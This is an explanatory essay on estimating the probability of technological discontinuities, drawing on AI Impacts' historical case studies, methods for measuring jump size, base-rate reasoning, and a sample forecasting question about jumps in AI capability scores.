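# Estimating the probability of a technological discontinuity: expert judgement and measured trends

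## What a technological discontinuity is and why its probability is hard to estimate

A technological discontinuity, or jump, is a single advance that far exceeds the past trend. Researchers often measure its size as the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives rose from roughly 0.5 to 2 on this scale over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, scored around 4,500.

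That jump can be converted into years of progress at the old pace. Going from 0.5 to 2 took two doublings in a thousand years, or 500 years per doubling. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes a little over eleven doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at that pace. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014), a case study by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of artificial intelligence, uses dated records instead of round figures and gets about 7,000 years. The number depends on how one draws the old trend. AI Impacts also tried a straight line, and an exponential curve that leaves out gunpowder, and got more than three thousand years both times.

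All of this concerns explosive power per kilogram, not per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 to build per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the bombs made by 1946. TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. This comparison is rough and favours TNT, since it counts only the explosive material for TNT but the whole weapon for the atomic bomb. Still, it shows no clear progress in cost. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post that compares atomic bombs with firebombing, likewise finds that their wartime costs were comparable and that atomic bombs had a clear advantage only by 1950.

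In a change of slope, by contrast, the rate of progress itself rises or falls and stays at its new level. Suppose a quantity stands at 50 and gains one point a year. If it reaches 70 next year and then resumes its old rate, it has made a jump of 19 years. If it instead starts gaining four points a year, it is only three years ahead of the old trend after one year but thirty years ahead after ten, though no single year's gain looks remarkable. Jumps and changes of slope often occur together. In the airspeed records covered by AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the Fairey Delta 2 made a jump of 19 years in 1956, and the record afterwards rose by 129 miles per hour a year, compared with 16 before.

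### Why forecasters of AI want the number

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether AI would advance gradually or suddenly, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Hanson expected a transition like the Industrial Revolution, spread over decades. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human-like to vastly superhuman in somewhere between a few hours and a few years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later took up the gradual side. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will usually have made the worse version first. He also made a testable prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

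In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied that precursors are easy to find and prove little. He argued that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, contained only a small amount of innovation over earlier AI but still broke the trend in Go performance. He wrote, "The real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways." Neither man treats a discontinuity as certain, or as impossible in every form; according to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. The disagreement is therefore partly about a probability, which one can try to estimate.

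AI Impacts had begun collecting past technological jumps to estimate how often they occur, as a starting point that evidence about AI could then raise or lower. It first published its investigation in February 2015. The collection is known to be biased because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. In 2020, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by judging a general list of technologies instead. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) applies the same approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. It starts from a very low rate for technology in general and finds no compelling argument for a higher rate in AI, but calls the question open.

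The probability of a discontinuity matters partly because sudden progress would give less warning. If progress is gradual, people can test systems somewhat below human level and see how they behave, and governments have time to get involved. If it is sudden, Astral Codex Ten points out, the conventional view may still be that transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives, and every safeguard has to be ready beforehand, without trial and error. A discontinuity could also give one party a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else can resist it. AI Impacts thinks that such an advantage arguably requires a large jump somewhere. If so, the advantage can't be more probable than the jump, and someone who gives the jump a 5% probability cannot consistently give the advantage 20%.

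Google DeepMind's plan for safe development, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), explicitly assumes that general capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. If they do, developers can test their safety methods on current models and fix the faults before somewhat stronger models arrive. The less predictable the gains, the wider the safety margins must be, until adequate margins become impractical. The plan can tolerate some surprises if they are moderate, rare and confined to a narrow skill. Some proposed methods depend on smoothness even more directly because they use one AI system to supervise a slightly smarter one, and *takes on takeoff* notes that a big jump in capability would make the supervised system much smarter than its supervisor.

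DeepMind assumes that progress will be smooth relative to research effort, but not necessarily over calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could surge, and progress would then look abrupt from year to year. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites AI Impacts' count of past jumps as one reason to expect no jump relative to effort.

### The probability behind the question

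In a hypothetical example, an analyst wants to estimate the probability that battery capacity per kilogram will jump within the next ten years. She picks 40 technologies she considers comparable, chooses a ten-year period for each without looking at what happened in it, and finds jumps in 4 of them. The 40 cases are her reference class, and 4 out of 40, or 10%, is the base rate. If she has no other information, 10% is also her prior, the probability she holds before looking at evidence about batteries in particular. The prior depends on the reference class. If she had included only the ten chemical technologies, and three of those had jumped, her prior would have been 30%.

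A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of ten years without a jump is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one jump. Adding up the ten annual rates gives nearly the same answer, 10%, but this shortcut fails for high rates and long periods. At 10% a year, it gives a 100% chance of a jump within the decade, when the true figure is about 65%.

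Now a laboratory announces a promising new cell. The analyst thinks such an announcement is three times as likely if a jump is coming as if none is. To update, she writes her 10% as odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies the first number by three. That gives 3 to 9, or 3 chances in 12, so her new probability is 25%. People will disagree about the factor of three. Laboratories often announce promising cells, and if they do so nearly as often when no jump is coming, the factor should be close to one and the 10% should hardly change.

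It is hard to judge her 25% from one case, since it is compatible with both a jump and no jump. Her calibration can be checked over many forecasts. If she is well calibrated, about five of every twenty events to which she gives 25% should happen. Forecasts of AGI offer little to check so far. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that was largely drafted by language models and checked by RAND researchers, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

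The last term is proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Capacity per kilogram is a proxy for how useful a battery is, and relative effectiveness is a proxy for how useful an explosive weapon is. A proxy can change without a matching change in what it stands for. Explosive power per kilogram rose more than 2,000-fold in 1945, but on AI Impacts' figures each dollar bought no more explosive power than before, and perhaps less. Proxies also tend to become less reliable once people target them, which is known as Goodhart's law.

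### Measured trends and human judgement

A forecaster can estimate the probability of a jump by measuring past trends and counting or modelling the breaks in them. Others can check the estimate, which is the method's great merit. Anyone who distrusts the 7,000-year figure can look up the data points, drop the one for gunpowder, and see what changes. But the method works only where records exist. AI Impacts could not say whether nuclear weapons were a jump in cost-effectiveness, because it lacked a long enough series of explosives prices. Such gaps may matter a good deal. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people value most, because people search hardest for improvements in them. A sample made up mostly of easily measured technical quantities could then make jumps look more common than they are on the measures that matter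 most to people.

Unlike a measured trend, expert judgement can cover a technology that has no records or does not exist yet, but the answer depends heavily on who is asked and when. According to a second post by Grace (2015), physicists mostly came to think nuclear weapons plausible from about 1939. A panel of physicists would probably have given the atomic bomb very low odds in 1935 and much higher odds in 1941, although the record of explosives hardly changed between those years. Well-informed people can also read the same history in opposite ways. Yudkowsky compares AI with nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and the Wright brothers' aeroplane, while Christiano compares it with chess programs, ships and world output. Astral Codex Ten uses an old name for such exchanges, "reference class tennis".

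Comparisons of this kind can also mistake the cause of a discontinuity. The jump in explosive power came from the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Grace (2015) observes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that writers who compare AI to nuclear weapons often have in mind something else, the moment when a pile of fissile material goes from nearly inert to violently reactive. The 7,000-year discontinuity in explosive power therefore doesn't support the argument that AI has a similar critical point.

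In practice the two approaches overlap. AI Impacts uses judgement to decide how to extrapolate a past trend and whether a new point clearly departs from it. A good expert will usually have looked at data on past trends.

The margin of error around a fitted trend describes how far points tend to scatter if the process that produced the earlier points continues. A jump is a break in that process, so the fitted curve gives no estimate of its probability, even when the trend is long and smooth. Comparing how well four different hazard rates fit with thirty years of smooth progress illustrates the difficulty numerically.

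| Hazard rate per year | Chance of thirty years without a jump | Chance of a jump in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 1% |
| 1% | 74% | 10% |
| 5% | 21% | 40% |

Thirty years without a discontinuity are substantial evidence against a rate of 5% and slight evidence against 1%, but they barely help distinguish 0.1% from zero. A forecaster who wants to choose among the upper three rows needs information from outside the trend, either from other technologies or from someone's understanding of this one.

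Longer records narrow the range, but only if we assume that the hazard rate is constant. In the thousand years before 1945, explosives had made no jump close to the size of that year's. If the hazard rate had been a constant 0.3% a year, the chance of going that long without such a jump would have been about 5%. An analyst in 1940 could therefore reasonably have treated 0.3% as an upper limit and put the chance of a jump in the next five years at 1.5% at most. That forecast was defensible for someone who knew only the history of explosives, but a physicist who had followed the work on fission had grounds for a much higher one.

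## Stating the event: metric, past trend, size and period

An analyst in 1940 could have put a limit of 1.5% on the probability that explosive power per kilogram would jump within five years by about as much as it did in 1945. The limit would be different for power per dollar, a smaller jump or a longer period. Nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of "a discontinuity in explosives" without specifying which quantity has to jump, from what trend, how far and by when, and who decides whether it has done so.

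### Choosing the metric

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds, to show how many metrics one invention can affect. A new gin might change the amount of cotton ginned per minute in perfect conditions, the amount per worker per day, the cost of ginning a dollar's worth of cotton, or the number of injuries. A large change in one of these need not come with a large change in the others. AI Impacts estimates that Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead in pounds ginned per person per day, but doubts that it made a jump of a century or more in cost.

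Small differences in the metric's wording can matter even more. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for the speed of sending a 140-character message across the ocean. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace points out that a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, because that record had hardly risen since the pyramids. It was only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structure in existence at the time.

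Some metrics include a technology only once it meets a separate requirement. In 1919 the first non-stop transatlantic flight crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner, a jump of 351 years in the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they did not affect this metric until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required, so sixteen years of progress entered the record at once. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had the range, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. The airspeed record has no jump of more than ten years in that period.

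Someone looking for a jump can also construct a metric that contains one. AI Impacts gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries to a particular street when one household there discovered the cheapest shop. It excludes such metrics, and its claim that jumps of more than about ten years are rare covers only "natural and desirable metrics". A forecaster can similarly choose a quantity that people tracked and cared about before the question came up.

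### Calculating the size of a jump

With the metric chosen, AI Impacts goes through its records one by one. In its own example, the last record was 600 units, five years ago, and the past rate of progress is 2 units a year. A new development now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and it came in five, so the jump is 95 years. As a formula:

jump in years = (new record − last record) ÷ past gain per year − years since the last record

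Because of the subtraction at the end, catching up after a long pause does not count. If the record of 600 had stood for a century, the trend value would now be 800, and a new record of 800 would be a jump of zero years. The new record would have to reach 820 to be ten years ahead.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate", one of at least 100 years "large", and either kind "substantial". The jump of 95 years is therefore moderate, five years short of large.

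When a trend is exponential, the same calculation uses percentage growth. If the 2 units a year come from a rise from 500 to 600 over fifty years, the equivalent exponential growth rate is about 0.365% a year. At that rate, getting from 600 to 800 takes 79 years instead of 100, and the jump shrinks from 95 years to 74. If the new record were 820, the jump would be 105 years on the straight line and 81 on the exponential curve, so whether it counted as large would depend on the choice of curve.

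AI Impacts leaves this choice to a researcher who follows some rules of thumb. The researcher treats a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. A trend that does not curve upwards counts as linear, and doubtful cases usually count as exponential. The past rate is the average rate between the first and last points of a chosen stretch of history, and the researcher reconsiders where that stretch should begin at each new record. A single surprisingly fast record does not change the expected rate, but after two in a row the researcher starts a new, faster trend.

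The choice of period used to fit the trend can matter as much as the choice of curve. The land speed record contains no jump of more than ten years' progress at the past rate relative to a single straight line through its whole history. AI Impacts divides the history into several lines and finds four such jumps, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

A record with fewer than two predecessors is not eligible to count as a discontinuity, because it has no trend to depart from. Records that follow a probable gap in the data are also excluded, since they may look like jumps only because the steps before them are missing. For example, two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, which AI Impacts thinks could easily reflect ignorance of other early machines.

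Finally, a researcher judges whether the new point clearly departs from an established trend. If it does, the jump counts as "robust". This judgement is necessary because a best guess at a noisy or sparse trend is often wrong. Grace gives the example of book production, where the data points lie up to a century apart, so a point a hundred years ahead of the curve is not very surprising. She counts the Eiffel Tower's jump of 54 years as robust but not its jump of 10,000 years. This step is the hardest for others to reproduce, and it strongly affects the results, since only 20 of the 88 substantial jumps passed. But AI Impacts publishes its verdict on each jump, so others can dispute the verdicts case by case.

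### How the curve decides the result

The SS Great Eastern was a giant iron passenger ship launched in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* has no long record of the largest ships of all kinds, so it compares the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest warships. This probably makes little difference, because the largest ship in the world three years before the launch was only about 4% bigger than the largest of those warships. The overall trend therefore cannot have been much steeper than the Navy's.

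The record for warships, measured in tons by an old formula for cargo capacity, rose from 1,522 in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or about 0.427% a year. The Great Eastern measured 22,990 tons, roughly six times the 1855 figure. At 0.427% a year, that increase would have taken 419 years, but it took three, a jump of 416 years. AI Impacts gets 407 years using displacement, the weight of water that a ship pushes aside. A single straight line through the same two warships would give nearly 1,800 years, but the growth was too uneven for that line to describe it well.

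The warships' growth was speeding up. AI Impacts noticed that 1 divided by the cube of the tonnage, plotted over time, gives a nearly straight line. Tonnage then follows a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date, here about 1869. The curve reaches the Great Eastern's 22,990 tons just before that date, so the ship was only 11 years early by this trend, or 13 years early if size is measured by displacement.

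The hyperbola predicts ships of every size by 1869, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most about 11 years early, whatever its size. Years ahead of the trend therefore can't show how exceptional a ship was, and the 11-year figure doesn't mean she was an ordinary one.

The hyperbola had fitted two centuries of records well, but it soon failed as a forecast because it implied infinitely large ships in 1869. A forecaster in 1857 could not have known that it was about to fail. Nobody built a longer ship than the Great Eastern until 1899, and Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* uses that date to put the ship's lead at 41 years. This measure needs no fitted curve, but nobody can calculate it until the rest of the world has caught up, which is too late for a question with a closing date.

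One way to choose between curves is to test them on later data that weren't used to fit them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, did this for four measures of AI capability in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early data and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. It then added another data point and repeated the test. On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. But several accelerating curves did almost as well. When the test doesn't clearly favour one curve, the forecaster has to name one in the question or require a jump on every plausible curve.

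The event statement also needs to specify the scale on which progress is measured. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* includes the time needed to travel around the Earth among its trends. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend on a linear scale, which counts the hours saved, but 27.5 years ahead on a logarithmic scale, which counts each halving of the time as equal progress. The logarithmic scale makes more sense here because a straight line in hours would eventually predict negative travel times.

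### Choosing how large the jump must be

AI Impacts' thresholds suit technologies that change over decades or centuries. For each of four trends, the table gives the gain beyond the trend's prediction that would count as a ten-year jump.

| Trend | Past rate | Gain needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive power per kilogram before 1945 | One doubling in 500 years | 1.4% |
| Tonnage of the largest warships to 1855 | 0.427% a year | 4.4% |
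| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index since April 2024 | 15 points a year | 150 points |
| A quantity that doubles every four months | Three doublings a year | About a billionfold |

For slow trends, ten years of progress is a low threshold. An explosive 1.4% better than expected would meet it but interest few people, and only the requirement of a clear departure from the trend excludes such cases.

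The threshold is unreasonably high for fast trends. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The table's 150 points exceed the 108-point gap between StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small language model from April 2023 that scores 54, and Claude Fable 5, which set a record in June 2026 and scores 162.

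A threshold of ten years would also miss the clearest jump in the index. OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, in September 2024. It scored 6.6 points above a record set less than three months earlier. Epoch AI puts progress among non-reasoning models at 6 points a year, so o1-mini was about ten months ahead of that trend. Epoch AI treats the arrival of reasoning models as both a one-off jump and a change to a slope two to three times as steep.

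Counting doublings avoids the dependence on the old rate. The Great Eastern was 2.6 doublings above the largest warship, and the first nuclear weapons were about eleven above earlier explosives. However, three doublings in a quarter are no surprise for a quantity that already doubles every month. Doublings also mean nothing on the ECI, because Epoch AI set the scale by giving one model 130 points and another 150, so a model with 200 points is not twice as capable as one with 100.

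A threshold can also be a number of standard errors, where one standard error is the typical size of a forecast's miss. In the example with 600 and 800 units, the trend predicted 610, so the new record was 190 units above the forecast. If such forecasts typically miss by 80 units, that is 2.4 standard errors, which is unusual but not astonishing. If they typically miss by 10 units, it is 19 standard errors, and something has clearly changed. This quantifies a judgement that AI Impacts leaves to a researcher. However, it measures surprise rather than importance, so on a very regular trend a lead of a few weeks could be many standard errors.

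A sensible definition therefore requires both a lead big enough to matter and a departure from the past trend too large to be noise. AI Impacts does this informally by looking for jumps that are large and robust.

A question must also specify the years in which the event can happen and the time within which the gain has to arrive. The second period is easy to forget when records come often. If a developer releases two models three weeks apart, each may be an unremarkable step even if together they make a jump. The period can also matter for a single event. Metal pellets that a rocket fired into space in 1957 kept moving away from the Earth, so the size of the jump in altitude depended on when one measured it. AI Impacts used their altitude after one day, which gave a jump equal to 35 years of progress at the past rate.

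### Continuous for whom?

One reader of Sempere's 2020 survey of technologies thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was close to useless. The reader argued that people can find a smooth curve behind anything if they have enough archives, hindsight and variables to choose from. Coronavirus cases also rose along a smooth curve. The reader proposed asking instead whether a change was abrupt for other large groups and their decision-making. For the Aztecs, for example, the progress of large ships was not at all continuous.

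Sempere replied that he had not set out to find smooth curves. Radar improved through several versions during the Second World War, but so quickly that he classed it as a discontinuity. The improvement affected German decisions, since German submarines became much less effective. He added that if he had explained away some jumps, his count would be a lower limit.

The complaint about hindsight is valid wherever people choose the metric after the event, because almost any invention is smooth on some metric and abrupt on another. Naming the metric and the curve beforehand removes most of this freedom to choose. Sempere did not do this in his survey, which relied on his overall impression of each technology.

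Surprise among decision-makers, though, is a different event from a break in a trend. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was about 500 years ahead of the past trend in the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic. Yet Grace argues that someone watching rockets could have predicted it, because rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes and an unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. The coronavirus, by contrast, followed a smooth curve but still caught governments unprepared. A forecaster who cares about surprise can ask about it directly, for instance whether the outcome will exceed the 95th percentile of the forecasts that a named group published in advance. No such forecasts exist for most historical cases, so a base rate for this kind of event would be hard to obtain.

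### Was GPT-3 a jump?

Sempere had also suggested, in passing, that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, was perhaps a discontinuity. Another reader called it almost a central example of continuous progress. Researchers had found a scaling law, a regular relation between the resources used to train a language model and how well it predicts text, and GPT-3 did about as well as the law implied. On this view, if anything had jumped, it was spending, which people can forecast separately.

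Others in the discussion disagreed. One replied that the law did not matter, only how far and how soon GPT-3 improved on the best previous result. Another pointed out that several of AI Impacts' historical jumps also came from sudden spending. The Manhattan Project, for example, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars by Grace's figures. The same participant noted that a model can follow the trend in predicting text and still make a jump in reasoning or writing code, but doubted that GPT-3 had.

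Much of this disagreement is about whether to plot performance against resources or against time. A model that obeys the scaling law cannot be a jump relative to the resources used, but it can be a jump over time if somebody suddenly spends far more than before. Both plots are valid, but a government that wants to know how much warning it will get needs the one against time.

GPT-3 appears to have been modestly ahead of the trend in model size. The largest language models grew from 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2019 to 17 billion in February 2020, and GPT-3 had 175 billion about four months later. A similar, roughly tenfold increase had just taken close to a year, so GPT-3 was seven or eight months ahead, though on a trend made of only two points. One participant calculated that even a secret trillion-dollar project, costing 10,000 times as much as the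 AI projects of the day, would have been slightly under four years ahead, because computing power for AI was growing so fast. AI Impacts would not record a lead that small as a discontinuity.

### A model question

The following question settles each of these choices for AI.

Will any AI model released between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029 be at least two years ahead of the past trend on the ECI? The trend is a straight line that starts at the score and release date of the highest-scoring model released more than 30 days before the new one. It rises by 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for the period since September 2024. A model qualifies if the lower end of its 90% interval, Epoch AI's published uncertainty range for the score, is at least 28 points, or two years' rise, above the line. All scores come from the first table that Epoch AI publishes 90 days or more after the new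 model's release. The question is void if no such table appears by 30 June 2030 for a model that might qualify and no other model has qualified.

Suppose the previous record is 180 points, from 1 January 2028, and a new model comes out on 1 July 2028. The line has reached 187, so the lower end of the new model's interval has to be at least 215. If the old record had stood for two years instead of six months, the line would have reached 208 and the requirement would be 236, so a model that only catches up with the trend after a pause does not qualify. The 30-day rule deals with a jump split between two releases. Because the test uses the lower end of the interval, a high but very uncertain score is not enough, and nobody has to judge by eye whether the departure from the trend is clear.

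A change of slope would not produce a false yes as long as new records are frequent. If progress doubled to 28 points a year and a new record appeared every three months, each would be only 3.5 points above the line.

The threshold of 28 points is demanding. It is roughly the gap between GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and GPT-5.3 Codex, released 21 months later. Among the record-setting models that Epoch AI lists from September 2024 to June 2026, o1-mini would have been furthest above such a trend line, by 3.4 points, or about three months. A forecaster who thinks a six-month lead would already matter can replace 28 with 7 and leave the rest of the question unchanged.

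## Counting jumps in trends that have been measured

A forecaster can start with a prior for a discontinuity based on how often other measured trends have jumped. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies and trends that might have jumped. Many came from acquaintances and from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora, and the researchers found others by searching Google Images for graphs with an abrupt rise. AI Impacts (2015) also offered $50 to $500 for an example, until November 2016.

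For each suggestion they examined, the researchers looked for historical records of any natural metric the technology might have affected. About fifty suggestions remain unexamined or unfinished, many for lack of data. The rest, plus cases the researchers found along the way, yielded 38 trends in 21 areas, including building heights and syphilis deaths.

AI Impacts sorted the jumps it found by size and by whether they clearly departed from the earlier trend.

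| | All jumps of at least 10 years | Large (at least 100 years) | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events that produced them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 16 (42%) | 12 (32%) |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Ten events produced 14 large robust jumps because one event can count on several metrics. The Pyramid of Djoser counts three times, on closely related measures of height, and the Great Eastern counts twice, on tonnage and displacement. Counting areas rather than trends gives 9 out of 21, or 43%, instead of 32%. Even this count overstates the variety of the evidence, because three of the nine areas concern speed across the Atlantic and the 1919 flight counts in two of them.

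Grace expects many small errors in the data but thinks the broad outline is right. She would be surprised if better work added or removed more than three of the robust events.

The investigation also found that an average trend had 0.001 large robust jumps a year, or one every thousand years. About 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps. These jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in an average trend, and 38% in the trends that had at least one.

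The figure of 0.001 is the average of the rates for each trend that AI Impacts considered comparable. AI Impacts also gives a pooled rate, the total number of jumps divided by the total years across every metric, of only about 0.0002. Suppose one trend has a single jump in 100 years and another has a single jump in 5,000. Their rates are 0.01 and 0.0002, which average about 0.005, but pooling them gives two jumps in 5,100 years, or about 0.0004. Thousands of years with poor data weigh heavily in the pooled rate, so the average is probably the better guide to modern technology.

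Most of the jumps came after 1800, but records from that period are also far better. Grace sees no obvious increase in the frequency of jumps within that period. Seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960.

### Why 32% is a loose upper bound

AI Impacts sought out likely jumps, so its 38 trends should contain more of them than 38 trends picked at random. The size of this bias is unknown, but its effect can be calculated for different assumed sizes. Of the 38 trends, 12 have a large robust jump and 26 don't. If trends with such a jump were ten times as likely to be included as trends without one, the true ratio would be 1.2 to 26, and only about 4% of trends in general would have one. The share would be 13% if they were three times as likely to be included, and 1.5% if they were thirty times as likely.

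Grace offers some indirect evidence on this factor. She at first thought jumps were very rare, partly because so many of the suggested trends turned out to be smooth. Later the researchers received better suggestions and also found jumps where they had not particularly been looking. She concluded that jumps were more common than she had believed and that the team had not been very good at searching for them. If so, a factor of thirty looks too high, but we can't tell from her impression whether three or ten is closer.

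Sempere had the same problem when he independently checked the Great Eastern. Someone had told him about the ship because it was surprising, and *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* warns that such a case is a poor basis for a base rate.

On the other hand, AI Impacts probably missed some jumps, because it often examined only part of a trend's history. For the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic, it covered 1492 to 1493 and 1841 to 1957 but skipped the three and a half centuries between. The only good source for that gap was a database of more than 36,000 voyages by slave ships. The database had just three record crossings, all so much faster than the rest that the researchers suspected errors or unusual ships.

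Sparse data can also hide a jump within the period examined. In experiments that slow down light, the delay of a light pulse over a short distance may have made a large jump in 1994, but the records are too poor to tell. For seven trends, the researchers usually had so little data that they could only ask whether one development looked abrupt, and they counted none of the seven as having a jump. Excluding these seven, the share of trends with a large robust jump would be 12 out of 31, or 39%.

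Gaps in the records can also produce false jumps. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, was 1,465 years ahead of the trend in crossing speed. AI Impacts had little else to compare the voyage with, and attributes its speed to chance, the crew's experience and their knowledge of where they were going. Requiring a clear departure from the trend removes this case and most others like it. That is a good reason to prefer the 32% figure, which applies this requirement, to the 53% figure, which counts jumps of any kind.

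The selection bias probably outweighs the missed jumps, because the researchers were looking for jumps from the start. But they did miss some, so the true share could be higher than 32%. The 32% is also the share of trends that jumped at any point in the records the researchers could examine, which cover more than ten thousand years for structure heights but only three for image recognition. A forecast for a particular decade needs a rate per year instead.

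### What lay behind the ten events

The suggested causes in this table come mostly from Grace, who often presents them as guesses.

| Event | Trend | Size in years of past progress | What probably contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Structure height | Over 1,000 | The start of a rapid series of pyramids |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
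| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A new kind of technology |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A better cable, after a long delay over funding |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | An unusual military aim |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and of payloads | 351 | A threshold in range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 | A new design theory and a valuable crossing |
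| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 | New physics and massive spending |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of payloads | About 500 | A threshold in range |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 | A new class of material |

Transatlantic speed records jumped when aeroplanes, and later long-range missiles, gained enough range to cross the ocean. Poor data can't explain the 1919 jump, because liners competed for an unofficial speed title, the Blue Riband, and AI Impacts considers the data for passenger steamships from 1841 to 1909 relatively complete.

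An unpowered missile's range depends on its speed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that the first one would have needed a horizontal speed below 2,314 knots to avoid a jump equal to a century of progress. At that speed, it would have landed within 300 kilometres of its launch site.

Grace puts the speed needed for the shortest crossing at about 7,000 knots. The previous record was 288 knots, set in 1945 by an airliner, the Lockheed Constellation, and the calculation implies that the record had been rising by about 18 knots a year. Even the slowest missile that could cross the ocean would therefore have been about 360 years ahead of the trend. Someone following the development of rockets could have forecast the jump and even its minimum size, and would have been unsure mainly of the date. They could not have forecast it from the record of actual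 crossings, which contained only ships and aeroplanes. The same reasoning should have worked for the flight of 1919, since anyone could follow the growing speed and range of aeroplanes.

The superconductor of 1987 was much harder to foresee. A superconductor is a material whose electrical resistance drops to zero below a certain temperature. The first one, mercury, was discovered in 1911 and had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin (K), or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. Over the next 75 years the record temperature rose slowly to just under 30 K. Physicists also thought their theory of superconductivity, which had won its creators a Nobel Prize, ruled out anything much above 30 K.

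In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 K, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*. The next year, a related material superconducted at 93 K. At the earlier rate of 0.41 K a year, this 58 K gain would have taken about 141 years instead of about one.

Before 1986, both the trend and the best available theory pointed away from such a jump. Afterwards, someone who updated quickly had a short time in which to predict one. The first ceramic was only 26 years ahead of an uneven trend, which Grace doesn't count as robust, so its temperature alone looked like a fairly ordinary record. But it had passed the supposed limit and belonged to a family of materials that nobody had explored, which gave physicists good reason to expect more surprises.

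Nuclear weapons also followed soon after a discovery in basic physics. Grace is unsure whether such cases show that new science makes jumps likely. One list she consulted has about 70 comparably important advances in basic science from the twentieth century, and at most two of them led to events in the table. Many of the others probably gave people no new ability right away. Discoveries that did would be a more useful reference class, but nobody has counted them.

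Unusual investment also contributed to several of the events. The Manhattan Project is the most obvious case, but even a poor investment can produce a jump. The Great Eastern apparently never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years, until its owners sold it and it was used to lay telegraph cables. As far as Grace can tell, it was built because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be a good idea. The Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away, carried a small payload and could hit only targets the size of a city. Its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building, in which case the jump in altitude came from a change in what people wanted, not from a new technical ability.

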